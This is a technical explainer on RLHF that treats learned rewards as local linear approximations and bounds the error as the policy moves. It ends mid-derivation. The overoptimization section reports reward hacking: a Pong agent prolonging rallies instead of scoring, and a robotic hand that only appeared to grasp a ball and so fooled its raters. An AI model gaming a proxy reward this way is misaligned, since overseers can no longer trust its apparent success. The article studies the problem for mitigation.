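# Learned rewards as local linear approximations, and how far a policy may move under them

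## What are a policy, a learned reward and a true objective?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Some tasks, such as video games, come with a score, but summaries and advice don't, and a training run can involve millions of outputs, so paying people to grade them all would be too expensive. Developers instead collect a limited number of human judgements, fit a model that predicts those judgements, and use its predictions as the score. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and most leading chatbots have gone through some version of it. The predicted score stands in for what people want, and it is most reliable on outputs like the ones the judges saw. Because training changes the outputs, developers have to decide how far the system may move before the score becomes unreliable.

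In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) introduced the modern form of the method. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, asked which clip was better, and fitted a reward to the answers while the agent was still learning. With less than an hour of comparisons, they trained a simulated robot to do backflips. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models. They subtracted a KL penalty from the reward when the model drifted from the one they had started with, partly to keep it in the range where the reward was valid. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's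 summary to the human-written reference in 61% of comparisons, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references. OpenAI later used the method for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes it as one of a wider set of techniques for training a language model after its initial training on web text.

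### A policy and its expected reward

A policy is the rule by which a model chooses its outputs, expressed as a probability distribution. For a language model, the policy π(y | x) is the probability of producing the whole response y given the prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

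A reward r(x, y) attaches a number to each response. The expected reward of a policy is the average of that number over the responses the policy produces:

J(π) = Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y), averaged in turn over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The model gives A 20% of the time, and the rewards are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B. The expected reward is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7. The advantage of a response is its reward minus this average, so A has an advantage of 0.8 and B has −0.2. Advantages change as the policy changes, even if the responses and their rewards stay the same. If the model gave A half the time, the expected reward would be 1.0 and the advantages would be 0.5 and −0.5.

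The true objective is the quantity that people want to increase. It is also a function of the policy, but evaluating it on every output is impractical or impossible. A learned reward, or proxy reward, is an easily computed score used in its place during training. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives an example from traffic control, where a few autonomous cars help regulate the flow of traffic among human drivers. The designer wants a short total commute for everyone and rewards average speed, because the two go together under ordinary driving. Papers in this area mostly write the true objective as the expected value of a hidden "true reward" that assigns one number to each output. This is convenient but does not cover everything people might want. For instance, variety across responses is a property of the whole distribution rather than of any single response.

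### Fitting a reward to comparisons

People find it hard to give consistent absolute grades, so the data usually consist of choices between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns scores into choice probabilities:

P(judge picks A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Fitting runs this backwards. The developer takes a language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of

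loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

With the scores above, the gap between A and B is 1, and the formula predicts that a judge picks A 73.1% of the time. The loss is 0.313 when a judge picks A and 1.313 when a judge picks B. Each choice of A pushes the gap up with a force of 0.269, and each choice of B pushes it down with a force of 0.731, so the pushes balance when judges pick A in 73.1% of comparisons. If judges picked A 90% of the time, the gap would grow to about 2.2. The scores are therefore on a log-odds scale, and when all judges agree on a pair, no finite gap is best.

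The loss depends only on differences between rewards. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that with fixed features the fit is an ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two responses' features, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the loss. Developers therefore choose the zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. This choice does little harm, because the advantage is also a difference between responses to the same prompt, so the constant cancels.

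Noise in human judgements limits how good any such fit can be. In the summarization work, researchers agreed with one another on 73% of comparisons. The fit can also be systematically wrong. When Stiennon and colleagues had people improve summaries with small edits that also shortened them, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger of the two reward models scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The compared responses come mostly from the model as it was when the judges saw them, so the score is most accurate near that model.

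### How the score changes the policy

A policy gradient method samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative one less so. In symbols, the update follows

gradient of J = average over sampled y of (r(x, y) − b(x)) × gradient of log π(y | x).

The baseline b(x) estimates the policy's average score on prompt x, so the bracket estimates the advantage. Lambert shows that a baseline that depends only on the prompt reduces the gradient's noise without changing its expected value. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) uses the mean score of several responses to the same prompt for the baseline. Other algorithms train a second network to predict the average.

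In the two-response policy above, suppose one parameter θ sets the probability of A as σ(θ). A sample of A contributes 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the gradient. A sample of B contributes (−0.2) × (−0.2) = 0.04, which also raises θ, since making B less likely makes A more likely. The average, weighted by the probability of each response, is 0.16, and adding that to θ raises the probability of A from 20% to about 22.7%. This calculation doesn't use the true objective, so the update makes A more likely even if the score of A is too high.

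### Rules and judges

Ackermann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of proxy: fitted reward models, rule-based checks and language-model judges. Rule-based checks compare a final answer with a known correct one, typically in mathematics. They usually require a set format so that a program can find the answer, and often add a separate reward for the format, which training can favour at the expense of correctness. Language-model judges are used where a rule is hard to write, such as for a proof or an answer with many equivalent forms. The developer prompts a language model with the question, the marking criteria and, if there is one, the reference answer, then converts its verdict into a number. A judge can give a wrong answer a high score because of its formatting. Neither rule-based checks nor judges need to be fitted to fresh comparisons, but both can reward something other than what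 the developer wanted.

### Agents that act over many steps

In standard RLHF, the response ends the episode and has no effect on the next prompt. But when a robot acts, or a language model runs a long series of commands, each action changes the situation in which the next one takes place. The policy is now π(a | s), the probability of action a in state s. The advantage of an action is the expected total reward from taking it and then following the policy, minus the average total reward from that state under the policy.

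The occupancy measure describes such a policy as a single distribution. It records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(state s and action a at step t).

With γ = 0.9, the first step has weight 0.1, the second 0.09, the third 0.081, and all the weights sum to 1. Laidlaw and colleagues use the identity that the normalized return, or the discounted total reward multiplied by 1 − γ, equals the average reward under μ. The normalized return is therefore an average of rewards under a distribution, as in the one-prompt case.

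A small example shows why action probabilities alone are not enough. An agent starts in a corridor, enters the left room with probability 20% or the right room with probability 80%, and stays there permanently. At γ = 0.9, the corridor has 10% of the occupancy (the agent's discounted time), the left room 18% and the right room 72%. If the agent instead chooses each room with probability 50%, each has 45% of the occupancy. The policy has changed only in the corridor, but an error in the left room's reward now matters 2.5 times as much.

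### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Three measures of the distance between an old distribution p and a new one q recur in this field.

- Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ Σ |q − p|. It is the largest change in the probability of any event, and it never exceeds 1.
- KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities, Σ q · log(q / p) when the average runs over the new policy's outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
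- Chi-squared divergence is Σ (q − p)² / p.

For the policy that moves from 20% to 50% on response A, total variation is 0.3. The KL divergence is 0.5 × log 2.5 + 0.5 × log 0.625 = 0.223 nats. Chi-squared is 0.09 / 0.2 + 0.09 / 0.8 = 0.5625. The table compares this move with another increase of 30 percentage points, on a response the old policy almost never gave.

| Probability of A | Total variation | KL, averaged over the new policy | KL, averaged over the old policy | Chi-squared |
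|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 50% | 0.30 | 0.223 nats | 0.193 nats | 0.5625 |
| 0.1% to 30.1% | 0.30 | 1.47 nats | 0.351 nats | 90.1 |

Total variation is the same for both moves. KL divergence differs between them, and differs much more when the average is taken over the new policy, as in the KL penalties used in RLHF. Chi-squared differs the most. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses the ratio q / p between occupancy measures, because an average over the new policy equals an average over the old one weighted by that ratio. Chi-squared is the variance of the ratio under the old policy. If the new policy produces something the old one never did, the ratio has no finite value there, and both chi-squared and the KL averaged over the new policy are infinite. An infinite value seems the right warning, since nobody has any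 data on such outputs.

For language models, KL divergence is convenient because it adds up over tokens. An average drift of 0.01 nats per token over 300 tokens gives 3 nats for the response, so a typical response is about twenty times as probable under the new policy as under the old. For agents, the choice of distribution matters as much as the choice of formula. In the corridor example, the total variation between the old and new action probabilities, averaged over where the agent spends its time, is 0.03, but between the occupancy measures it is 0.30.

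### Overoptimization and the gold-reward method

Overoptimization is training a policy past the point where increasing the learned reward also increases the true objective. Christiano and colleagues saw an early case in the game Pong when they fitted the reward only on comparisons from the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Lambert distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized model earns a higher score on new prompts too, but a higher score no longer means better performance on the true objective. "Reward hacking" is a looser term for much the same thing, though Laidlaw and colleagues reserve it for a policy whose true reward has fallen below that of the policy it started from, so a model can be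 well past its peak true reward without meeting their definition.

Observing the peak requires measuring the true objective at many stages of training, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, simulated the human judges instead. They treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold reward, as the true objective. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They fitted proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to those labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and measured the gold score during training. Earlier papers had used similar stand-ins on a smaller scale. Christiano and colleagues used the game's own score to answer some of the comparisons, and Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier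 of product reviews as a mock labeller.

The method makes the gap between proxy and truth easy to measure at any distance, and most of the quantitative evidence on the subject depends on it. But the gold model's labels are consistent in a way that people's are not. The gold model also comes from the same family of language models as the proxies, so they may make the same mistakes, in which case the proxies would look more accurate than they would against human judges. The main limitation Gao and colleagues name is the gap between what labellers choose and what people intend. They cite a robotic hand from the 2017 work that learned only to appear to grasp a ball, which human raters approved. A gold-reward experiment cannot show this kind of failure, because its labels are correct by definition.

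## In what sense is a learned reward a local linear approximation?

Close to a point, a smooth curve looks like a straight line, and the line through that point with the same slope is the curve's linear approximation. In the analogy to training, the policy is the point, the true objective is the curve, and the reward is the slope. The analogy is exact for some objectives and loose for others, including the kind that most work on RLHF assumes.

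### A small example

Suppose a model answers a request in style A with probability p and in style B otherwise, and its developer wants variety. Let the true objective be the chance that two independent answers differ in style:

U(p) = 2p(1 − p).

At p = 0.2, U is 0.32. The slope of U is 2 − 4p, or 1.2 at this point, so raising p by one percentage point should add about 0.012. (It adds 0.0118.)

The developer could turn this slope into a reward by scoring A 1.2 higher than B. Training that maximized only the average score would make the model always answer in style A. The reward predicts a gain of 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 from that move, but U would actually fall by 0.32, to zero, because the answers would have no variety. The best policy is p = 0.5, where U is 0.5.

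| New p | Gain predicted from p = 0.2 | Real gain | Slope at the new p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 0.96 | −0.32 | −2 |

### The first variation

With many possible responses, each has its own slope. The first variation, or functional derivative, is the function g that lists them. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) defines it through small changes to the distribution. If h(y) is the probability that response y gains or loses, so that all the h(y) sum to zero, then for small ε

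U(π + εh) = U(π) + ε · Σ_y h(y) · g(y) + terms that shrink faster than ε.

When the set of responses is finite, g(y) is the partial derivative of U with respect to π(y). *Fenchel Tilting* (Bobrin, Zhdanov and Dylov, 2026) describes g as a marginal reward. Moving a little probability from response y to response x changes U at the rate g(x) − g(y).

In the variety example, U = 2 · π(A) · π(B), so g(A) = 2 · π(B) = 1.6 and g(B) = 2 · π(A) = 0.4. If we instead write U as 1 − π(A)² − π(B)², then g(A) = −0.4 and g(B) = −1.6. The difference between g(A) and g(B) is 1.2 in both cases, and only this difference matters, because any probability that A gains comes from B. Similarly, adding the same constant to every Bradley–Terry score leaves the differences between scores unchanged.

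An expected reward J(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r(y) is linear in the distribution of outputs. Its partial derivative with respect to π(y) is r(y) for every policy, so its first variation is the reward itself. If a model follows one policy 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 times the first policy's plus 0.1 times the second's. The variety objective is not linear, because always answering A or always answering B scores zero, but an even mixture of the two scores 0.5.

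### Fit error and curvature error

Let r be the learned reward, g the marginal reward at the current policy π, and π' the policy after training. The real gain is a sum of three terms:

U(π') − U(π) = Σ_y (π'(y) − π(y)) · r(y)   (predicted gain)

+ Σ_y (π'(y) − π(y)) · (g(y) − r(y))   (fit error)

+ [U(π') − U(π) − Σ_y (π'(y) − π(y)) · g(y)]   (curvature error).

The first two terms add up to the gain that the exact marginal reward would predict, and the last is the actual gain minus that prediction. The identity therefore holds for any learned reward and any move, as long as U has a first variation at π. However, r must be in the units of U. Bradley–Terry scores are log-odds, so a developer might have to rescale them before the sizes of the terms are meaningful.

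Suppose the learned reward scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5, a gap of 1.0 instead of the correct 1.2. Moving from p = 0.2 to p = 0.5 then has a predicted gain of 0.30, a fit error of 0.06 and a curvature error of −0.18, which add up to the real gain of 0.18. For a move to p = 1, the terms are 0.80, 0.16 and −1.28. Better labels could remove the fit error but would not change the curvature error. The developer has to move the policy less or recalculate the slope at the new policy to reduce the curvature error.

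### Objectives that average a fixed score

Suppose that the value of a response doesn't depend on what else the model produces. Each response has a true score r*(y), and U is the policy's average score. The marginal reward is then r* at every policy, and the curvature error is zero at any distance. Fit error therefore accounts for the whole gap between predicted and real gains.

Much of the theory of RLHF starts from this assumption. Liu, Shi and Sun, for example, treat reward hacking as a problem of making decisions with a misspecified model. The gold scores in Gao and colleagues' experiments are also fixed for each response.

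This is a serious objection to calling a learned reward a linear approximation, because the objective is already linear and there is nothing to linearize. The learned reward becomes unreliable far from its data for the same reason as any other regression, not because of Taylor's theorem. The difference matters in practice. A developer who knew r* exactly could maximize it without limiting how far the policy moves, but in the variety example even the exact slope is misleading if the policy moves too far. Old comparisons also stay valid when the score is fixed, because a judge's choice between two responses is still correct after the policy changes.

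The analogy also fails close to the starting point, because a learned reward is not guaranteed to have the right slope there. A tangent line has the same slope as the curve where they touch, so its error is small even relative to a small step. If a learned reward scores a common bad response above a common good one, even the first step can lower the true objective.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) models the learned reward as the sum of a true component and a spurious one. The spurious component is a feature that is associated with preferred responses in the data but doesn't itself make a response acceptable. Length could be one if the longer summaries the judges saw happened to be better. Once the relation between the two components changes, optimizing the reward can shift probability towards responses that are high only in the spurious component.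 The paper constructs a two-point case in which RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

In this setting, the learned reward is local, but calling it a linear approximation is mostly figurative. Limiting how far the policy moves can still help because it keeps the policy in the region the labels cover.

### Probabilities and parameters

Expected reward is not linear in the policy's parameters, even when each response's reward is fixed. The network outputs a logit for each response, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities. If two responses have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, and the policy chooses the first with probability σ(θ) = 0.2, expected reward rises at a rate of 0.16 per unit of θ. A linear approximation predicts that raising θ by 10 would add 1.6, but no policy can gain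 more than 0.8.

*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei et al., 2020) proves with a three-action example that the expected reward is not concave in the policy's parameters, so it can dip below the straight line between two of its points. The actions have rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1. One policy chooses uniformly and has an expected reward of 0.667. Another chooses the actions with probabilities 18%, 32% and 50% and has an expected reward of 0.518. Averaging the two policies' parameters gives an expected reward of 0.5917, slightly less than the 0.5923 from averaging their probabilities.

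The same thing happens within a response. Suppose a two-token response requires two choices that each have probability 10%, so the response has probability 1%. Doubling both probabilities raises it to 4%, whereas adding the two first-order effects to the original 1% predicts 3%. Similarly, an agent's expected return is linear in the occupancy measure but generally not in the action probabilities when the agent makes several decisions in sequence.

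The chain rule separates the two sources of curvature:

gradient of U with respect to θ = Σ_y g(y) × gradient of π(y) with respect to θ.

The first factor comes from the objective and the second from the network. A policy gradient method re-estimates the second factor whenever it computes a new gradient from new samples, while the reward stays the same. An optimizer may therefore need small steps even when the reward is perfect, so a failed large step is not by itself evidence of a bad reward.

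### Objectives that depend on the whole distribution

For diversity, risk and worst-case quality, the reward is the slope of the objective at the current policy. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), for example, averages the scores of the worst outputs, such as the lowest 20%. Suppose a model's outputs score 0 in 10% of cases, 5 in 40% and 10 in 50%. The lowest 20% are then half zeros and half fives, so the CVaR is 2.5. Moving one percentage point of probability from 0 to 5 raises it to 2.75. Moving one from 5 to 10 leaves it unchanged, because the lowest 20% are still half zeros and half fives, so fives and tens have the same marginal reward at this policy. Once the zeros are gone and fives make up less than 20% of outputs, replacing a five with a ten raises the CVaR, so tens then have a higher marginal reward than fives.

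*Flow Density Control* (De Santi, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2025) classifies many such objectives for image and molecule generators. It lists lower-tail CVaR as concave in the output distribution, but Bobrin and colleagues call it convex. It is convex, because it is the maximum of a family of linear functions of the distribution, one for each cutoff score. Whether an objective is convex or concave determines the sign of the curvature error. A convex objective lies on or above its tangent, so the linear prediction never overstates the gain, whereas a concave one, like the variety objective, lies on or below its tangent, so the prediction never understates the gain.

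For example, *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) studies language models whose answers are either right or wrong, using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and its slope with respect to p is k(1 − p)^(k−1). With eight attempts, the slope is about 5.6 when the model succeeds 5% of the time and 0.06 when it succeeds half the time. An extra success is therefore worth about 90 times as much on the harder problem. *CurveRL* (2026) derives the corresponding slope for other smooth functions of each prompt's success rate.

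Matrenok and colleagues also show that a fixed reward is sometimes enough. With a KL penalty, ordinary training on right-or-wrong scores has the same optimal policy as training on pass@k if the developer multiplies each prompt's scores by the slope of pass@k at the final success rate. They calculate this rate before training by estimating the reference policy's success rate and solving an equation with one unknown.

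Without a penalty, there may be no such fixed reward. In the variety example, the slope at the optimum is zero, so the corresponding reward scores both styles equally and every policy gets the same score. Maximizing any other fixed reward sends p to 0 or 1. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) prove a general version for agents in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that never randomizes, but some objectives, such as exploring as evenly as possible, can require randomness.

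This wider class of problems is called general-utility reinforcement learning. The objective is a function of the occupancy measure, and in standard reinforcement learning that function is linear. *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020), an early paper on the class, obtains the gradient by solving a separate optimization problem. In the subclass called convex reinforcement learning, the developer minimizes a convex function or, equivalently, maximizes a concave one. Examples include matching an expert's occupancy measure, exploring evenly and penalizing visits to unsafe states. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also assumes that the objective is smooth, which limits how quickly the slopes can change as the occupancy measure changes.

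*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) shows that, at any policy, the gradient of a general objective equals the ordinary policy gradient for a reward R_π, the derivative of the objective at the current occupancy measure. The method estimates how often the agent visits each state and action, then calculates R_π from those frequencies. It uses the same trajectories to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the discounted total of R_π from taking that action and then following the policy. Standard reinforcement learning doesn't need to calculate R_π because its reward is fixed.

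Economists had worked out the same mathematics decades earlier for choices between gambles. Machina (1985), in *Generalized Expected Utility Analysis and the Nature of Observed Violations*, starts from the independence axiom, which says that someone who prefers gamble A to gamble B should still prefer A when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third gamble. Together with complete and transitive preferences, the axiom implies that a person's valuation is linear in the probabilities. Experiments find systematic violations, so Machina drops the axiom and assumes only that the valuation is smooth. Each distribution then has its own "local utility function", which ranks small changes from that distribution correctly. Bardsley (1993), in *Local utility functions*, notes that this function doesn't stay the same under large changes in risk.

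Machina recovers the exact value of a large change by adding up the local utilities along a path. In the variety example, the slope falls evenly from 1.2 at p = 0.2 to −2 at p = 1, so its average is −0.4. Multiplying by the distance of 0.8 gives −0.32, the real loss. Recalculating the reward along the way therefore gives the right answer, while using only the initial reward does not. The experiments concern people's choices between risky prospects, so they are weak evidence about what people want from the whole range of a model's outputs.

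Developers also cannot learn an objective of this kind from ordinary comparison data. A judge who sees one answer in each style doesn't know that the model uses style A only 20% of the time. If the judges are indifferent between the styles, the fitted reward has a gap of zero between them, and the missing 1.2 is all fit error. A developer who wants variety has to calculate the marginal reward from samples of the model's output, or show judges many outputs together. So in most RLHF, the learned reward estimates a fixed score per response, even if the developer cares about the whole distribution.

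### Preferences relative to the current policy

A reward can also measure how often a response beats the current model's responses. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a preference model that takes two responses, y and y', and predicts the probability P(y ≻ y') that a randomly chosen person prefers y. The reward for y is its average win rate against responses from an opponent policy. As long as the opponent is fixed, a new policy's win rate is an ordinary expected reward with no curvature error. But if the opponent is the current policy, the reward changes with every update.

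These rewards need not be the slope of any objective. In one of Munos and colleagues' examples, three judges rank three responses as follows:

- The first judge prefers y3 to y1 and y1 to y2.
- The second prefers y2 to y3 and y3 to y1.
- The third prefers y1 to y2 and y2 to y3.

Each judge is consistent, but two out of three prefer y1 to y2, two out of three prefer y2 to y3, and two out of three prefer y3 to y1. The best response to a model that always gives y2 is y1. Once the model always gives y1, the best response is y3, and once it always gives y3, the best response is y2 again. On each leg of this cycle, the new response's win rate is 1/6 higher than that of the response it replaces, so the slopes add up to a gain of 1/2 around the cycle. If the reward were the slope of some function of the policy, that function would have to be 1/2 higher when the policy returned to its starting point,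 which is impossible because a function has only one value at each point. The reward correctly indicates how to beat the current policy, but it is not a local linear approximation to any function of the policy.

Munos and colleagues aim instead for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that wins at least half the time against any other. In the example, this policy gives each response a third of the time. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents another algorithm for finding such policies, and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to diffusion models.

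Munos and colleagues used a summarization experiment to test whether updating the opponent matters. They trained one model against the fixed starting model and another against itself, and a large language model judge preferred the self-play model's summaries in 78.9% of comparisons. But the self-play model won only 48.9% of comparisons against a conventional RLHF model with a fixed reward. The RLHF model used a different kind of learned model for its reward, and Munos and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as fair. The results support updating a win-rate reward as the policy improves, but they don't show that a fixed Bradley–Terry reward is worse.

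### Judgements that the reward model cannot represent

Conventional reward models depend on the current policy in a less obvious way. Munos and colleagues consider a Bradley–Terry fit with unlimited comparisons between responses drawn from a policy π. They prove that the fitted scores reproduce each response's average win rate against π, even if they mispredict individual comparisons. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank responses by how well they do against π.

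With the three judges above, that ranking depends on the data. The table shows the average win rates, which determine the order of the fitted scores, for two data policies.

| Data policy (y1, y2, y3) | Win rate of y1 | Win rate of y2 | Win rate of y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 61.7% | 50% | 38.3% |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 50% | 38.3% | 61.7% |

The judges' preferences are the same in both fits, but y1 ranks above y3 in the first and below it in the second. Munos and colleagues prove that some dependence of this kind arises whenever Bradley–Terry scores cannot reproduce the preferences exactly. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) finds a related weakness. Adding near-copies of an existing response to the data can substantially change the fitted reward, because the other responses are then compared with that kind of response more often. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026)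 connects this to the Borda count, a voting rule with the same sensitivity to near-duplicate candidates.

The problem can arise even without cyclic preferences. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) assumes that people have a fixed true reward but that no setting of the reward model's parameters matches it. Suppose the true score of a summary with n sentences is 6n − n², which peaks at three sentences, and the reward model can only multiply the length by a constant. If the policy writes one or two sentences, the longer summary scores 3 points higher, so the best-fitting constant is 3. If it writes four or five, the longer summary scores 3 points lower, so the best constant is −3. Collecting more data from the first policy would still give a constant of 3.

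Here a straight line approximates the curve of the score as a function of the response's features. The objective is still linear in the policy, and all of the resulting error is fit error. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama describe overoptimization in these terms, as covariate shift (a change in the inputs to a model) under misspecification. The parameters that best fit the starting policy's responses are generally not the ones that best fit the current policy's responses, so training may not reach the best policy even with unlimited data and computation. To correct for this, they give more weight to old comparisons that resemble the current policy's output.

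How much this matters depends on how flexible the reward model is. A large network can represent a score that rises and then falls with length, and the more closely it can match people's judgements, the less its best fit depends on which policy supplied the data. Even a large network can't represent a cycle if it assigns one score to each response, but a preference model that compares two responses directly can. With unlimited data and enough capacity, that model's predictions for any pair the data policy could produce don't depend on the policy. With limited data, it may still be inaccurate on responses the data policy rarely gave.

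## How large can the error grow as the policy moves?

Fit error and curvature error grow at different rates as the policy moves. For a small step, the curvature error is tiny compared with the predicted gain, but the fit error can cancel a fixed fraction of that gain however small the step is. For a large step, either error can exceed the predicted gain. A developer who can bound both errors can calculate the least a step could add to the true objective.

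### Curvature error and smoothness

An objective is L-smooth if its slope changes by at most L for each unit of distance the policy moves. Suppose the policy moves in a straight line over a distance d. By the time it has travelled a distance t, the slope has drifted by at most L·t from its starting value. Adding up this drift over the whole move gives

|curvature error| ≤ L·d² / 2.

For a step of size d, the predicted gain is G·d, where G is the slope at the start, and the error is at most L·d²/2. Halving the step therefore halves the predicted gain but divides the limit on the error by four. The guaranteed gain is the predicted gain minus this limit, or G·d − L·d²/2. It is largest at d = G/L, where it is half the predicted gain, and falls to zero at d = 2G/L.

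In the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), the slope is 1.2 at p = 0.2 and falls by 4 for each unit of p. The step with the largest guaranteed gain is 1.2/4 = 0.3, which takes p to 0.5, the true optimum. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at p = 0.8, where the real gain is also zero. The limit is exact here because the slope falls at the same rate everywhere.

For most objectives the rate varies, and L must be at least as large as its highest value anywhere along the path. Pass@8, for example, is the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If training raises the success rate of a single attempt from 5% to 50%, the linear prediction is a gain of 2.51, but pass@8 can't exceed 1 and the actual gain is 0.66. L is about 41 on this path, so the curvature error could be as large as 4.17, and the gain is guaranteed only to be at least −1.65.

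Other objectives, such as CVaR, aren't smooth. If a model's outputs score 5 in 20% of cases and 10 in the rest, the CVaR at the 20% level, which is the average of the worst 20%, is 5. If one percentage point of the outputs moves from 5 to 10, that average rises to 5.25, but if one percentage point moves from 10 to 5, it stays at 5. No single slope fits both directions, so the error can grow in proportion to the step.

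The network also adds curvature, and Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured some of it in *Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation*. To predict how a policy trained on many tasks would respond to fine-tuning on a few of them, without running the training, they approximated the change in each action's log-probability by a first-order expansion in the network's parameters. They tested it on four-layer networks in simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole and manipulating objects with a robot arm. When the parameters had moved by 1% of their original size, the average error ranged from 0.3% to 2%, depending on the environment. It rose to as much as 10% when the parameters had moved by about 5%.

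These percentages are squared errors relative to the squared log-probability, so 10% corresponds to a typical error of about 32%. If the error grew with the square of the distance, the squared error would grow with the fourth power, increasing ten-thousandfold as the distance rose from 0.1% to 1%. In the pole-balancing task, the squared error rose only about eightfold, from 0.12% to 0.98%. On the robot-arm tasks, the spread between runs was larger than the average, so the figures don't establish any growth rate. They also concern the policy's probabilities, not its reward, so they don't show how much true reward would be lost if the policy moved by 5%.

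### Three bounds on fit error

Let e(y) = r(y) − g(y) be the amount by which the learned reward overrates response y. If training moves the policy from π to π', fit error reduces the real gain by

Σ_y (π'(y) − π(y)) · e(y),

which is the rise in the average overrating. As with rewards, adding a constant to e changes nothing. Nobody knows e for every response, but three inequalities limit the sum using a single number that describes the errors and another that describes the move.

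The simplest uses the largest error. The absolute differences between the two policies add up to twice the total variation, so the sum is at most

2 · TV · max |e|.

Total variation never exceeds 1, so the loss can't exceed twice the largest error, however far the policy moves. But this bound requires a limit on the error for every response the new policy might give, including responses no judge has seen, and a developer can rarely justify such a limit.

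A second inequality needs only the typical size of the error on the old policy's own responses. Write the sum as an average over the old policy, with each response weighted by how much its probability has changed:

Σ_y π(y) · (π'(y)/π(y) − 1) · (e(y) − ē), where ē is the average of e under π.

Statisticians call this step a change of measure. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares. For the first bracket, the root-mean-square is the square root of the chi-squared divergence, and for the second it is the standard deviation of e. The loss is therefore at most

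√(χ² · Var(e)).

Moving A from 20% to 50% in the two-response policy gives a chi-squared divergence of 0.5625, whose square root is 0.75. In the earlier variety example, the learned reward had a gap of 1.0 between the styles instead of 1.2, so e differs by 0.2 between them and has a standard deviation of 0.08. The bound is 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06. This equals the fit error because probability can move in only one direction when there are only two responses.

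Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove a closely related bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. The average error after the policy moves is at most √(1 + χ²) times the root-mean-square error on the data used to fit the reward. If the prompts have changed as well, they write the multiplier as the product of a factor for prompts and a factor for responses, so a prompt factor of 1.5 and a response factor of 2 could triple the error. They note that developers usually can't observe the root-mean-square error directly, because pairwise choices don't reveal the true scores.

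This bound requires the old policy to have some chance of giving every response the new one gives. For an agent, the distributions must also be occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on the change in action probabilities alone can guarantee a gain in true reward.

The third inequality replaces chi-squared with KL divergence, in exchange for an assumption about extreme errors. Suppose the errors have Gaussian-like tails of scale σ, meaning that the average of exp(λ(e − ē)) under the old policy is at most exp(λ²σ²/2) for every λ. A standard inequality, due to Donsker and Varadhan, says that for any positive λ

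λ · (average of e under π' − ē) ≤ KL + log(average of exp(λ(e − ē)) under π) ≤ KL + λ²σ²/2.

Dividing by λ and choosing the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest, √(2·KL)/σ, gives a loss of at most

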